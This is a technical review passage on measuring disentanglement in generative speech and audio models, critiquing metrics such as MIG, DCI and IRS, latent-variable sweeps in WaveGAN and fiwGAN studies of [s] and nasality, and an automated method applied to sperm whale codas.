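*Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar score for speech models. It trains a classifier to identify the speaker from two joined descriptions of a recording, one meant to capture the spoken content and the other the speaker's voice. The score is the fraction of the classifier's evidence that comes from the content part, so zero would indicate perfect separation. But the score could also be low because the voice part was easier for the classifier to use, even if the content part also revealed the speaker.

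### Three standard metrics

Researchers have standard scores for comparing disentangled models, most of them designed for models with an encoder. To compute these scores, they encode data with known properties and compare the latent values with those properties. Two of the three best-known scores also work for a GAN, because they need only a table of latent values and measured properties, which researchers can make by generating random samples and measuring them.

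**The mutual information gap (MIG).** Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, measure how much each latent variable reveals about each property. For every property v, they take the most informative variable, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the property's entropy. The score is the average over all K properties:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

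If half of the outputs contain [s], the entropy of its presence is 1 bit. If one variable provides 0.6 bits of information about whether [s] is present and the next best provides 0.1, the gap is 0.5. The subtraction is meant to give a low score when several variables share a property. Beguš's seven variables for [s] had almost equal coefficients, so their gap would be close to zero, even though their combined effect on [s] is strong. The gap is also zero if [s] occurs exactly when two random bits are equal, because neither bit alone provides any information about [s].

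The more serious problem for scoring a sweep is that MIG doesn't penalise side effects. *FAVAE* (2019) notes that MIG can be high when a single variable absorbs all the properties. A variable that controlled [s], pitch and vowel at once would score well above the other variables on each of them. MIG also needs a lot of data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a common method that sorts 10,000 points into 20 bins per variable. For speech, using that many points means relying on a detector.

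**Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).** Eastwood and Williams introduced these three scores in 2018, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, restate and extend them. The researcher trains a model to predict each property from the latent variables and records how important each variable was. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. Completeness is high when each property depends on few variables. Disentanglement, the one closest to selectivity, is high when each variable matters for few properties:

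$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i)$$

Here P_i lists how the importance of variable i divides among the K properties, and H_K is the entropy of that division, scaled so that an even split gives 1. If the importance divides as 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, the score is 0.33. The selectivity ratio for the same division is 0.75, so numbers from the two scales can't be compared.

DCI scores depend heavily on the prediction model. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) tested the metrics on latent values that were pure noise. With lasso regression, DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness were still above 0.3 because the regression kept a few accidental links, which were counted as real, whereas with a random forest the scores were near zero. Carbonneau and colleagues consider the random forest version the best all-round metric, though it was also the slowest they tested. Eastwood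 and colleagues warn that some measures of importance are based on average performance, so they can miss a variable whose effects cancel out.

**The interventional robustness score (IRS).** Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, a paper published at a conference in 2019, start from the properties instead of the latent variables. They hold one property fixed, change all the others, and record the largest shift in the average latent value that the encoder returns. They average this worst case over the values of the fixed property and compare it with the largest shift when nothing is fixed:

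$$\mathrm{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average worst shift, target property fixed}}{\text{largest shift, nothing fixed}}$$

If changing the voice and the vowel can shift a latent value by 0.2 while [s] stays the same, and changing everything can shift it by 0.8, the score is 0.75.

The worst case can reveal problems that averages hide. In one of their image models, a latent variable that tracked the size of a shape ranked in the top 18% on feature importance and the top third on mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% on IRS, because moving or rotating the shape could also change the variable considerably.

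IRS needs an encoder and data that cover many combinations of properties. In a fiwGAN only the Q-network could serve as the encoder, so IRS could test the code bits but not the noise variables. It would measure whether the Q-network's estimate of a bit stays the same when the voice changes, whereas a sweep tests whether changing the bit leaves the voice unchanged. IRS also assumes that the researcher has measured every property that varies. When Carbonneau and colleagues hid some of the properties underlying a perfect representation, its IRS fell.

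These metrics often disagree. Suter and colleagues compared five kinds of autoencoder, and the one that came first on IRS came last on feature importance. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of one model on each of two image collections and ranked them with each metric. Many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. Carbonneau and colleagues advise reporting each kind of score separately for every property and repeating the calculation several times.

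### What the metrics give on speech

In *Learning Disentangled Speech Representations*, Brima, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) created 184,560 synthetic utterances with known speakers, texts and speaking styles, and used them to score an audio autoencoder called RAVE. They compared MIG with explicitness, which measures how well a simple classifier can recover a property, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

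| Property | Highest MIG | Explicitness, best single dimension | Explicitness, all 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.027 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Speaking style | 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The model clearly retains this information but spreads it over many dimensions. For speaker identity, that may not be a flaw. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a voice combines simpler properties, some of which even speech experts can't list, so we shouldn't expect one number to represent it.

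Baas and Kamper (2023), in *Disentanglement in a GAN for Unconditional Speech Synthesis*, show that a poor generator can get a good score. They measured path length, the average distance that a classifier's internal features move when the latent values change slightly. Shorter is supposed to be better. WaveGAN scored 1.03, while their own model, which sounds much more natural, scored 35. They call WaveGAN's result somewhat misleading, because its outputs vary so little that the features barely move. A generator that ignored its latent values and always made the same sound would have a path length of zero. When they removed a training technique from their own model, its speech quality collapsed, but its path length improved to 10.8.

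Their other score, linear separability, measures how well straight boundaries in the latent space divide the spoken digits. WaveGAN scored much worse on it than their model. Before computing the score, they dropped the half of the outputs their classifier was least confident about. This is standard practice for the metric, but it removes most of the outputs a listener would find unintelligible.

More recent evaluations tend to score the intended change and the side effects separately. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) swap a group of latent values between two samples, decode the results, and use a classifier to check that the chosen property changed and the others did not. This is close to a two-step sweep. They report that swapping can reveal combined effects that a prediction model may miss. Their audio consists of melodies, whereas *MF-Speech*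 (2025) separates speech into content, timbre and emotion. It tests each part on its own task and on the others', for example by trying to identify the emotion from the timbre part.

Two papers from autumn 2026 are relevant to measuring side effects. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* tests for timbre by measuring average pitch, the spread of pitch and the average frequency of the sound. It avoids the usual speaker-recognition features because they also respond to habits such as speaking rate. For the same reason, a speaker-similarity score in a sweep could indicate a new voice when only the tempo had changed. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* judges what a representation contains from the speech that a second network generates from it. It treats the result as a lower bound, because the second network may fail to express something the representation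 contains.

### Labellers and detectors

Every score above depends on a person or program deciding what changed. Beguš labelled all the outputs in the reduplication study himself, and he and Zhou labelled the 20 [s] sets themselves. But Beguš published waveforms and spectrograms of the 25 clean sets, so others can check them.

For the clean category, it is better to mix the target sweeps with the control sweeps, play the first and last output of each set in random order, and ask the labeller to write down every difference. The researcher then sorts the answers into the five categories by the rule fixed beforehand. Hiding the latent values isn't enough, because a labeller who knows the study is about [s] will listen to the first consonant.

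A second labeller shows how far the categories depend on the person. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is rare. If two people each mark 7% of the outputs as containing [s], completely at random, they will agree on 87% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two labellers each find that [s] disappeared in 11 of 20 sets, and they agree on 18 of the 20, their kappa is 0.80. Their kappa for classifying sets as clean or not clean would probably be lower, and readers need that value to interpret the 40% and the 73%.

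With a detector, one can correct the average for known errors. If it finds a share h of the real [s] sounds and raises a false alarm in a share f of the outputs without one, then the true share p follows from the detected share q:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

If the detector's hit rate h is 95% and its false-alarm rate f is 5%, it understates a drop in [s] by a tenth, so a true fall of 55 percentage points is measured as 49.5. Both rates have to be measured on generated sounds from both ends of the sweep. If false alarms are more common at one end, the results will show an effect where there is none. Baas and Kamper report that their classifier is 98.1% accurate, but they measured this on real recordings.

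Detector errors matter more when the score depends on a whole series of outputs. Suppose a set of 16 outputs never contains an [s], and the detector has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each. It will report at least one [s] in 56% of such sets. In practice, neighbouring outputs sound alike, so errors will tend to cluster and the figure should be lower. Even so, the detector should register a change only if it lasts for several steps, or compare only the first and last outputs.

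## When several dimensions share the control, and when retraining moves it

Sweeping one latent variable works best when that variable alone controls a property. Often several variables share the control, and the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Training the same kind of network again can also move the control to different variables. Either problem can make a sweep seem to fail even when the generator controls the property well.

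### Nasal sounds in English and French

Chen and Elsner studied nasality because it works differently in French and English. In French, a nasal vowel can be the only difference between two words. "Pote" (buddy) has an oral (ordinary) vowel before the [t], while "ponte" (a clutch of eggs) has a nasal one. In English, vowels become nasal only before a nasal consonant, as in "ban" but not "bad", so linguists usually treat nasality as a feature of the consonant alone. A generator that matched these descriptions would have separate controls for vowel and consonant nasality in French, and a single control for both in English.

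They trained one ciwGAN on each language, using only the vowel and final consonant of each syllable. They then trained two more on artificially balanced data.

| Training examples | English | French | Balanced English | Balanced French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral vowel + stop | 5,570 | 2,577 | 5,570 | 1,031 |
| Vowel + nasal consonant | 3,159 | 1,031 | 5,570 | 1,031 |
| Nasal vowel + stop | 0 | 1,031 | 0 | 1,031 |
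| Nasal vowel + nasal consonant | not marked | 47 | not marked | 1,031 |

A small neural network labelled the outputs by estimating whether the middle of a short stretch of sound was nasal. The French version learned from labelled nasal vowels, which the English version didn't have. After the screen and the single sweeps described earlier, Chen and Elsner swept pairs of candidates together from -5 to 5, on a grid of 121 combinations.

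The English results mostly fit the linguists' description. Only two of the seven candidates, z₁₃ and z₉₀, controlled nasal consonants, and z₉₀ dominated when the two were moved together. No candidate controlled nasal vowels separately. The best two, z₄ and z₃₇, mainly affected the consonant, and wherever the detector found a nasal vowel it also found a nasal consonant.

In the French network, z₄ and z₃₇ controlled nasal consonants, and z₈₈ and z₉₁ controlled nasal vowels. Within each pair, the effect of one variable depended on the value of the other. For example, nasal vowels tended to appear when z₈₈ was positive and z₉₁ was negative.

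Balancing the data changed both results. In the balanced English network, z₆₀ affected vowels as well as consonants. The network tended to produce a nasal consonant unless z₆₀ and z₆₈ were both negative, and a nasal vowel when neither z₆₀ nor z₇₁ was negative. It also produced some nasal vowels before stops, a sequence that its training data did not contain. In the balanced French network, z₆₀ and z₇₁ controlled nasal consonants, but no variable controlled nasal vowels alone.

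The balanced French result is surprising because each kind of vowel appears equally often with each kind of consonant in that training set, which should make separate controls easier to learn. Chen and Elsner conclude that how a network divides up the control depends on the frequency of each syllable type and on whether the language uses the contrast to distinguish words. That is plausible, but they trained only one network on each data set, so differences in the random starting weights could also explain the results. The balanced French data also contained only one vowel quality, [o], which makes the comparison with natural French harder to interpret.

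### The interaction contrast

Statisticians say that two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. To measure this, choose a low and a high value for each variable, a₀ and a₁ for the first and b₀ and b₁ for the second, and hold all the other latent values fixed. The interaction contrast is the effect of a when b is high, minus the effect of a when b is low:

$$I = [m(a_1,b_1) - m(a_0,b_1)] - [m(a_1,b_0) - m(a_0,b_0)]$$

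If the two effects simply add up, the contrast is zero. The table shows the share of outputs with a nasal vowel in three imaginary networks.

| | Both low | Only a high | Only b high | Both high | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 10% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 0 |
| Each strengthens the other | 10% | 40% | 40% | 100% | +30 points |
| The second adds nothing | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | -30 points |

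If a researcher starts with both variables low and raises one at a time, the sweeps cover only the first three columns, which are identical for all three networks. Only the outputs with both variables high can distinguish the networks.

Repeating a one-variable sweep on many random draws helps a little, because an effect that varies from set to set is a sign of interaction, as in the earlier example with 3a + 2ab. But the sets differ in all the other latent values at once, so the researcher can't easily tell which of them is responsible. Suppose a French network produced a nasal vowel exactly when z₈₈ was positive and z₉₁ was negative. A sweep of z₈₈ from -1 to 1, with z₉₁ drawn at random, would produce a nasal vowel in half of the sets. z₈₈ would then look like an unreliable control, even though z₈₈ and z₉₁ together determined exactly when the vowel appeared.

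Testing pairs is practical if the list of candidates is short. Seven variables form 21 pairs, and testing all 128 combinations of high and low values would cover every pair at once. The contrast needs more outputs than a simple effect to reach the same precision. With 100 independent outputs for each combination and shares near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points for the contrast, compared with 14 for the difference between two shares. Using the same random draws in all four combinations will usually reduce both margins.

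An interaction can appear in the output even when the network combines two features in a simple way, because percentages can't exceed 100. Suppose [s] appears in 50% of outputs, and raising either of two variables multiplies its odds by nine, whatever the value of the other. Raising one gives 90%, and raising both gives 98.8%. The second increase adds 8.8 points, compared with 40 for the first, so the contrast is about -31 points, even though the two effects add exactly on the log-odds scale of a logistic regression.

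Something similar could explain the results for the English consonants. In the first sweep, z₁₃ had a strong effect while z₉₀ stayed within its training range. On the grid, where z₉₀ went as far as -5 and 5, z₁₃ had no clear effect. Chen and Elsner report no clear interaction between the two, but an effect that disappears when another variable becomes extreme is an interaction by definition. The extreme values of z₉₀ may simply have determined the output regardless of z₁₃.

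A sum followed by a threshold can also produce both patterns in the balanced English network. If a nasal consonant appears whenever the sum of the two variables, a + b, exceeds a low threshold, one high value is enough. With a higher threshold, both have to be high. On a grid of a and b values, the border between nasal and oral outputs would run diagonally. If the network required two separate conditions, the nasal region would have a square corner. Chen and Elsner describe the regions by the signs of the two variables, which is too coarse to distinguish these cases. A diagonal border would be encouraging for a researcher, because it would mean that a single control exists, in a direction between the two axes.

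### How many variables make a one-to-one mapping?

In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) described the results for [s] as "an almost one-to-one mapping" between individual latent variables and the sound. Chen and Elsner object that several variables jointly control nasality, so a network doesn't have an independent dimension for every phonological feature.

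The objection is right about the stronger reading, that a variable which can force an [s] is the only control over it. Beguš found seven variables for [s] in the original study, and any of several may be able to force an [s] at extreme values.

However, Chen and Elsner tested the noise variables, and training rewards the generator only for making the code recoverable, not the noise. Their results therefore don't show whether the bits of a fiwGAN's code are also entangled, which has to be tested separately.

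### Why the recordings cannot choose the axes

The earlier example of pitch and loudness showed that rotating the axes of normally distributed noise can mix two controls without changing the collection of sounds. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues extends this to any latent space with two or more variables that are independent and have a probability density. For every such space, there are infinitely many reversible functions f that mix all the variables but leave their joint distribution, and therefore that of the sounds, unchanged:

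$$f(z) \sim z \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(f(z)) \sim G(z)$$

The discriminator receives only sounds, so a generator that applies f before G achieves the same adversarial loss as G alone.

WaveGAN draws its noise uniformly from a cube, but this does not fix the axes, even though a rotated cube no longer fills the same space. One can stretch each variable until it is normally distributed, rotate, and then squeeze the results back into the interval from -1 to 1. With two variables and a rotation of 45 degrees, this turns the point (0.5, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37), so changing one of the old variables changes both of the new ones.

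The theorem shows that the data do not rule out tangled axes, but training won't necessarily produce them, since the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure may all favour some axes over others. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, tested how strong such preferences are in normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that turn an image into its latent code and back. They trained flows on small pictures of faces with different random seeds and counted how many of the 2,352 latent features recurred from one run to another. None recurred in ordinary flows. When they added a penalty that pushed the effects of different variables towards right angles, about 120 recurred, and about 150 after longer training.

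A suitable assumption can make many features reproducible, but most features still varied between runs. If some combinations of factor values never occur, many different sets of axes may also satisfy the right-angle condition, so Simon and colleagues assume that every combination occurs. English nasality doesn't meet this assumption, because nasal vowels don't occur before stops.

### Three bits and eight words

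Binary codes have the same problem, and their alternatives can be counted. Beguš and Zhou trained a fiwGAN with three bits on eight words from TIMIT: "ask", "dark", "greasy", "oily", "rag", "year", "wash" and "water". They gave its Q-network 1,067 new recordings and regressed the presence of frication ([s] or "sh") on the three bits it returned. They counted four of the words as containing frication: "ask", "greasy", "wash" and "dark", which qualified because many of its recordings include the start of "suit".

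| Bit | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | -0.5 | 0.004 |
| φ₂ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| φ₃ | -2.5 | less than 0.0001 |

Changing φ₃ from 1 to 0 multiplies the odds of frication by about 12. Beguš and Zhou conclude that the network encodes frication with φ₃ = 0.

To judge this conclusion, one needs to know how often a bit would line up with frication if the network assigned codes without any regard to sound. Three bits give eight codes, and there are 40,320 ways to assign eight codes to eight words. To make one bit mark exactly the four words with frication, choose the bit (3 ways) and the value that marks frication (2 ways), then arrange the four frication words among their four codes (24 ways) and the other four among theirs (24 ways):

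$$\frac{3 \times 2 \times 24 \times 24}{8!} = \frac{3456}{40320} \approx 8.6\%$$

Even a perfect match would therefore occur by chance in about one in 12 networks. Beguš found the same probability for a similar match in his 2020 eight-word network.

However, the regression is also consistent with an imperfect match. Suppose three of the four frication words have φ₃ = 0 and the fourth has φ₃ = 1, with the other four words split the opposite way. If all eight words were equally common, the coefficient would be about -2.2, close to the observed -2.5. In 43% of the possible assignments, one bit separates the words at least this well while the other two bits are unrelated to frication. The chance of a pattern like the observed one is therefore between 8.6% and 43%, depending on how strictly one defines such a pattern.

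The very small p-value doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the test assumes that the 1,067 recordings are independent. They are repetitions of eight words, and if a word usually gets the same code, its hundredth recording adds little information about how the network groups words. In 89% of all possible assignments, at least one bit would be associated with frication, and with so many recordings, nearly all of those associations would be highly significant. The result for φ₃ is therefore weak evidence that the network has a frication feature, though it is a good reason to sweep that bit in the generator.

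### What a null result means

In the remaining 11% of assignments, no single bit is associated with frication, although the full code determines it. For example, a word might contain frication exactly when φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. All three regression coefficients would then be near zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the code is unrelated to frication. The mutual information gap does not detect this pattern either.

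The same can happen with noise variables, without any interaction. In the original [s] study, seven variables had coefficients of about 1.3 each. Treated as a vector in the latent space, these coefficients have a length of about 1.3 × √7, or 3.5. If a vector of the same length pointed diagonally, so that all 100 variables contributed equally, each coefficient would be only 0.35, about twice its standard error. No variable would stand out in the screen, even though the generator's control of [s] would be just as strong.

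A sweep that finds no effect therefore shows only that moving this variable by itself over this range didn't measurably change the property. The property may lie along a direction that combines many variables. Before concluding that the latent values have no effect, a researcher should test all the regression coefficients together. In the diagonal example, dividing each coefficient by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up would give about five times the total expected by chance, even though hardly any of the coefficients would be convincing individually.

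A null result can also come from a pattern in the training data. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) describes "disallowed combinations" in image generators. For instance, a control that added wrinkles to adult faces had no significant effect on a child's face. English vowels may be a similar case. The discriminator never received a real syllable with a nasal vowel before a stop, so it would probably have penalised a generator for using a separate control for nasal vowels.

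This makes Chen and Elsner's null result for English vowels more believable, as does the separate control that the same method found in their French network. But the English detector could still be the cause of the null result, and running the French detector on the English outputs would be an easy way to check.

### Searching for directions

When labels are available, a regression already supplies a direction. Its coefficients form the arrow described above, and to sweep along it, a researcher changes every variable in proportion to its coefficient:

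$$z' = z + \alpha n, \qquad n = \frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|}$$

Here β is the list of coefficients, n is β scaled to length 1, and α is the distance moved. Beguš did nearly this when he set all seven variables to the favourable ends of their ranges.

With standard errors of about 0.17, noise in the other 93 coefficients would tilt the estimated direction roughly 25 degrees away from the true one. Dropping weak variables would reduce this error, but if the true direction is spread thinly across many variables, it would also remove part of that direction. Labelling more outputs is better, and a reliable detector makes that practical.

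Several methods work without labels. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) uses only the weights of the generator's first layer. If that layer multiplies the latent values by a matrix A, moving a distance α along a direction n adds αAn to its output. The method looks for the unit-length directions that make this change largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. For WaveGAN, A has 16,384 rows and 100 columns, so AᵀA is only 100 by 100 and the calculation takes almost no time.

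Härkönen and colleagues instead generate many random outputs, find the directions in which an early layer's activations vary most, and use regression to map those directions back to latent values. In WaveGAN's first layer, before negative values are removed, the two methods should agree closely. The noise variables are independent and equally spread out, so the activations vary most in the directions that A stretches most.

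A third method, from *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), trains a set of directions together with a second network. The second network receives two outputs, one from the original latent values and one from values shifted along a direction, and is trained to predict which direction was used and how large the shift was. This resembles the Q-network's task, except that the generator is already trained. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) compares all three methods on image generators and adds a fourth, which searches for the largest changes in a deeper layer.

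These methods find directions that have large or easily recognised effects, which may not be the ones that interest a phonetician. The strongest direction in a speech generator could well be overall loudness. Even good directions can mix properties. One of the leading directions Härkönen and colleagues found for faces changed both head rotation and apparent gender. Each direction therefore needs the same tests as a single variable, on new outputs and with measurements of side effects.

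The natural experimental control is a set of random directions of the same length. In a generator of cat pictures with 512 latent dimensions, Härkönen and colleagues fixed the eight leading directions and randomised the rest. The pose stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

### Retraining with new seeds

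Beguš and Zhou (2021) say that the seven variables for [s] will vary between training runs of the same model. "z₁₁ controls [s]", however well tested, is therefore a claim about one trained network. A claim about the architecture or about English would have to be something like "networks of this kind concentrate the control of [s] in a few variables", and testing that requires training several networks.

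Runs can differ greatly. Locatello and colleagues trained each of their image models with 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

Retraining is also a rough test of disentanglement. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) assumes that disentangled models resemble one another, except in the order and sign of their variables and how many they use, while entangled models are each entangled differently. According to *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020), such comparisons usually involve 5 to 50 models.

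Agreement between runs is limited evidence that a network has learned the real factors behind the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning the same representation in every run from learning the one that matches those factors. For example, a network could mix [s] with a high voice in every run because the two went together in the recordings. Retraining would show that this representation was stable, but detecting the mixture would require measuring whether changing the latent variables that control [s] also changes the pitch of the voice.

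To compare runs, a researcher has to match variables by their effects, since z₁₁ in one network has no special relation to z₁₁ in another. Galperin and Köthe encode the same image in both networks and compare how each variable would change it. A GAN can't encode a recording, so for speech the practical alternative is to measure each variable's average effect on [s], pitch, duration and so on, and pair the variables whose effects are most similar.

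The runs also need to be independent. In Chen and Elsner's study, z₄ and z₃₇ were the best two candidates for nasal vowels in the English network and the pair that controlled nasal consonants in the French one. Both balanced networks used z₆₀ and z₇₁. A pair drawn at random from 97 noise variables would match a given pair about once in 4,700 tries, so two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The pairs may have matched because the networks started from the same random weights. If so, the four networks show less about the effect of the starting weights than four independent runs would.

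The chance baseline makes it easy to plan a test for the eight-word network. A researcher could train ten networks with different seeds and count how many have a bit, not necessarily the same one each time, that marks exactly the four words with frication. If codes are unrelated to sound, three or more of the ten will have such a bit about 5% of the time, and four or more less than 1% of the time.

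## Estimating effects automatically: the test applied to sperm whale calls

A listener can judge whether a generated English word begins with [s], but nobody can judge sperm whale calls this way because nobody knows which differences between calls matter to whales. In their August 2026 study, Beguš and colleagues replaced the listener with programs that measure the sound, and replaced the count of successful sets with statistical estimates. They call the method causal disentanglement with extreme values (CDEV).

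Sperm whales communicate in codas, short series of clicks that they learn from one another. Biologists classify codas by the number of clicks and their timing. A 5R coda has five evenly spaced clicks, and a 1+1+3 coda has two widely spaced clicks followed by three in quick succession. Different clans use different codas, but nobody has established that a coda refers to anything.

### The network and the sweep

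The dataset contains about 22 types of coda, and the two most common make up 65% of recorded codas. Beguš and colleagues trained their network on the five most common types, all with four or five clicks. They also excluded many recordings in which whales called over each other, leaving 2,209 codas. Excluding the longer types let them test whether the generator would produce types of coda that were not in its training data.

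The network is a fiwGAN with 95 noise variables and five code bits, numbered 0 to 4. Five bits give 32 codes, far more than are needed for the five coda types, so a bit could stand for a property that several types share. For each of their 2,500 lists of noise values, Beguš and colleagues moved one bit at a time from -1 to 12.5 in 22 steps and kept the other four at 0, which produced roughly 275,000 sounds.

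A click detector filters each sound and ignores peaks that are closer together than clicks in real codas. A program then uses the detector's output to compute the number of clicks, the average interval between them and the standard deviation of the intervals, which is low when the clicks are evenly spaced. To measure frequency, the program keeps the band from 2 to 16 kHz and computes the average frequency of each click, weighted by energy. The mean of these values describes the whole coda, and their standard deviation measures how much frequency varies between clicks.

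### Average and incremental effects

Let M(t) be the average measurement over all 2,500 lists when the bit equals t. The first estimator is the average effect defined earlier, here for a move from a baseline t₀ to t:

$$\hat{\tau}(t) = M(t) - M(t_0)$$

With so many lists, chance hardly matters, so any doubts about the results concern the measurements and their interpretation.

Beguš and colleagues use -1 and 1 as baselines. At -1, a coda is only beginning to emerge from noise, so an effect relative to -1 includes the appearance of the coda itself. Zero would be a better baseline because the generator received zeros in training. Every sweep would also start from the same sounds, since all five bits are 0 when the tested bit is 0.

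The second estimator, the incremental effect, is the average change in the measurement per small increase in the latent value. Beguš and colleagues use it because it needs no baseline. With K equal steps of size Δ, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{M(t_k) - M(t_{k-1})}{\Delta} = \frac{M(12.5) - M(-1)}{13.5}$$

The values in the middle cancel, so the estimate equals the average effect over the whole sweep divided by the length of the sweep. The two agree by arithmetic, so the estimate doesn't corroborate the average effect, although Beguš and colleagues write that it does. The result also depends on the choice of range, as it did before on the choice of baseline. An example with two imaginary bits shows this.

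| | Bit A | Bit B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clicks at -1 | 3 | 3 |
| At 1 | 5 | 6 |
| At 12.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Average effect, -1 to 12.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Incremental effect, whole sweep | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Incremental effect above 1 | 0.35 | 0 |

Bit B has the larger effect between -1 and 1, but bit A ranks first on all three estimates because most of the sweep lies above 1. A plot of the change at each step is more informative because it shows where in the sweep the effect occurs and needs no baseline.

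### Codas of different lengths

Codas with more clicks tend to have shorter intervals, so a bit that adds clicks would seem to control spacing as well. To separate the two, Beguš and colleagues estimate the incremental effect on spacing separately for each number of clicks, n, and add up the signs of the estimates:

$$S = \sum_n \text{sign}(\hat{\theta}_n)$$

The sign score, S, reaches its minimum when a bit shortens the intervals in codas of every length, and is zero when the bit shortens them in half of the groups and lengthens them in the other half. With six independent groups, a bit that had no effect would get the same sign in all six about 3% of the time. A tiny effect counts as much as a large one, so the individual estimates should be reported with the score.

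Grouping codas by number of clicks can make the comparison misleading, because the tested bit can change that number. A noise list that gives five clicks when the bit is set to 1 might give eight when it is set to 10. The five-click groups at the two values would then contain different noise lists, so a difference in spacing could come from the noise rather than the bit. With a generator, this is easy to fix by comparing only the noise lists that give five clicks at both values.

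### A second model as a cross-check

Beguš and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict each measurement from all 100 inputs. It uses boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction among the inputs.

The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders of the n inputs:

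$$s_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(\text{before } j, \text{ and } j) - v(\text{before } j)\right]$$

Here v is the expected prediction given the inputs revealed so far. The earlier example was m = 3a + 2ab, which has an average of 0 and equals 5 when a and b are both 1. Revealing a = 1 first raises the expectation to 3, and revealing b = 1 then adds 2. Revealing b first changes nothing, and a then adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 4 for a and 1 for b.

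The trees had no penalty for using irrelevant inputs, so they could fit spurious patterns. Beguš and colleagues tested whether trees of varying complexity would still attribute effects to the same bits as the other estimators, and the trees did so for the bits the researchers had identified. This is a reasonable check for patterns that an average could hide, but it can't reveal a faulty click detector because the trees learn from the same measurements. The effects attributed to the noise variables were also small, partly because the test varies the bit over a range of 13.5 and each noise variable over a range of only 2.

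### What each bit controls

| Property | Main bit | What is not clean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 1 | Effects are mixed between -1 and 1, and bit 3 keeps an effect above 1 |
| Interval between clicks | 1 | The same bit controls the number of clicks |
| Regularity of the intervals | 1 | Bit 3 has a smaller effect |
| Mean frequency | 0 | The other bits settle at smaller effects |
| Regularity of frequency across clicks | 3 | Bits 0 and 1 also have effects, and bits 1, 2 and 4 may not have levelled off |

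The bits were always 0 or 1 in training, and at those values no single bit controls the number of clicks. The evidence that bit 1 controls it comes from higher values, where the effect of bit 1 keeps growing while the effects of the other bits level off. As explained earlier, this growth is better evidence than the levelling off.

Raising bit 1 also adds clicks to the codas and makes the clicks closer together and more evenly spaced. In real whales, codas with more clicks also have shorter intervals and are often more regular. Beguš and colleagues conclude that the generator learned this connection, even though no coda in its training data had more than five clicks. Some of the generated codas resemble 9R, a type with nine evenly spaced clicks.

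This is the paper's most impressive result, but two of the three properties may be the same. Suppose a coda has intervals of 300, 300, 150 and 150 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 75 milliseconds. If it is played twice as fast, its rhythm stays the same but the standard deviation falls to 37.5 milliseconds. A bit that only sped up the clicks would therefore appear to make them more regular. Dividing the standard deviation by the average interval would separate speed from rhythm.

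The detector could also cause errors. The generated sounds get noisier at extreme values, and a program that looks for peaks separated by a minimum spacing could report many closely and evenly spaced clicks in noise. This explanation is less likely because the conclusions held when Beguš and colleagues changed the detector's settings, and because the click counts for the other four bits levelled off. The second reason is convincing only if those bits made the output about as noisy as bit 1 did.

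Beguš and colleagues don't match any property to bits 2 and 4. Since training rewards the generator for making every bit recoverable, these two probably control something that nobody measured. The sweeps also can't show how the bits interact, because each sweep varied one bit and kept the other four at 0.

### Retraining and an earlier version

Beguš and colleagues trained a second network with different random seeds and six bits instead of five. One bit again stood out for its effect on the number of clicks, but it was bit 0 rather than bit 1, and bit 4 also had some effect. They therefore claim that networks of this kind reliably concentrate the number of clicks in one direction of the latent space, not that bit 1 has any special meaning. Two networks are weak evidence for "reliably", and they report this comparison only for the number of clicks. The two new results, on frequency, come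 from a single network.

The researchers also tested the main network at an earlier point in training, epoch 12,500 rather than 14,600. The same bit controlled the number of clicks, so the effect was not a brief one that appeared only at the end of training. But the two versions share most of their training, so this is weak evidence about what another network would learn.

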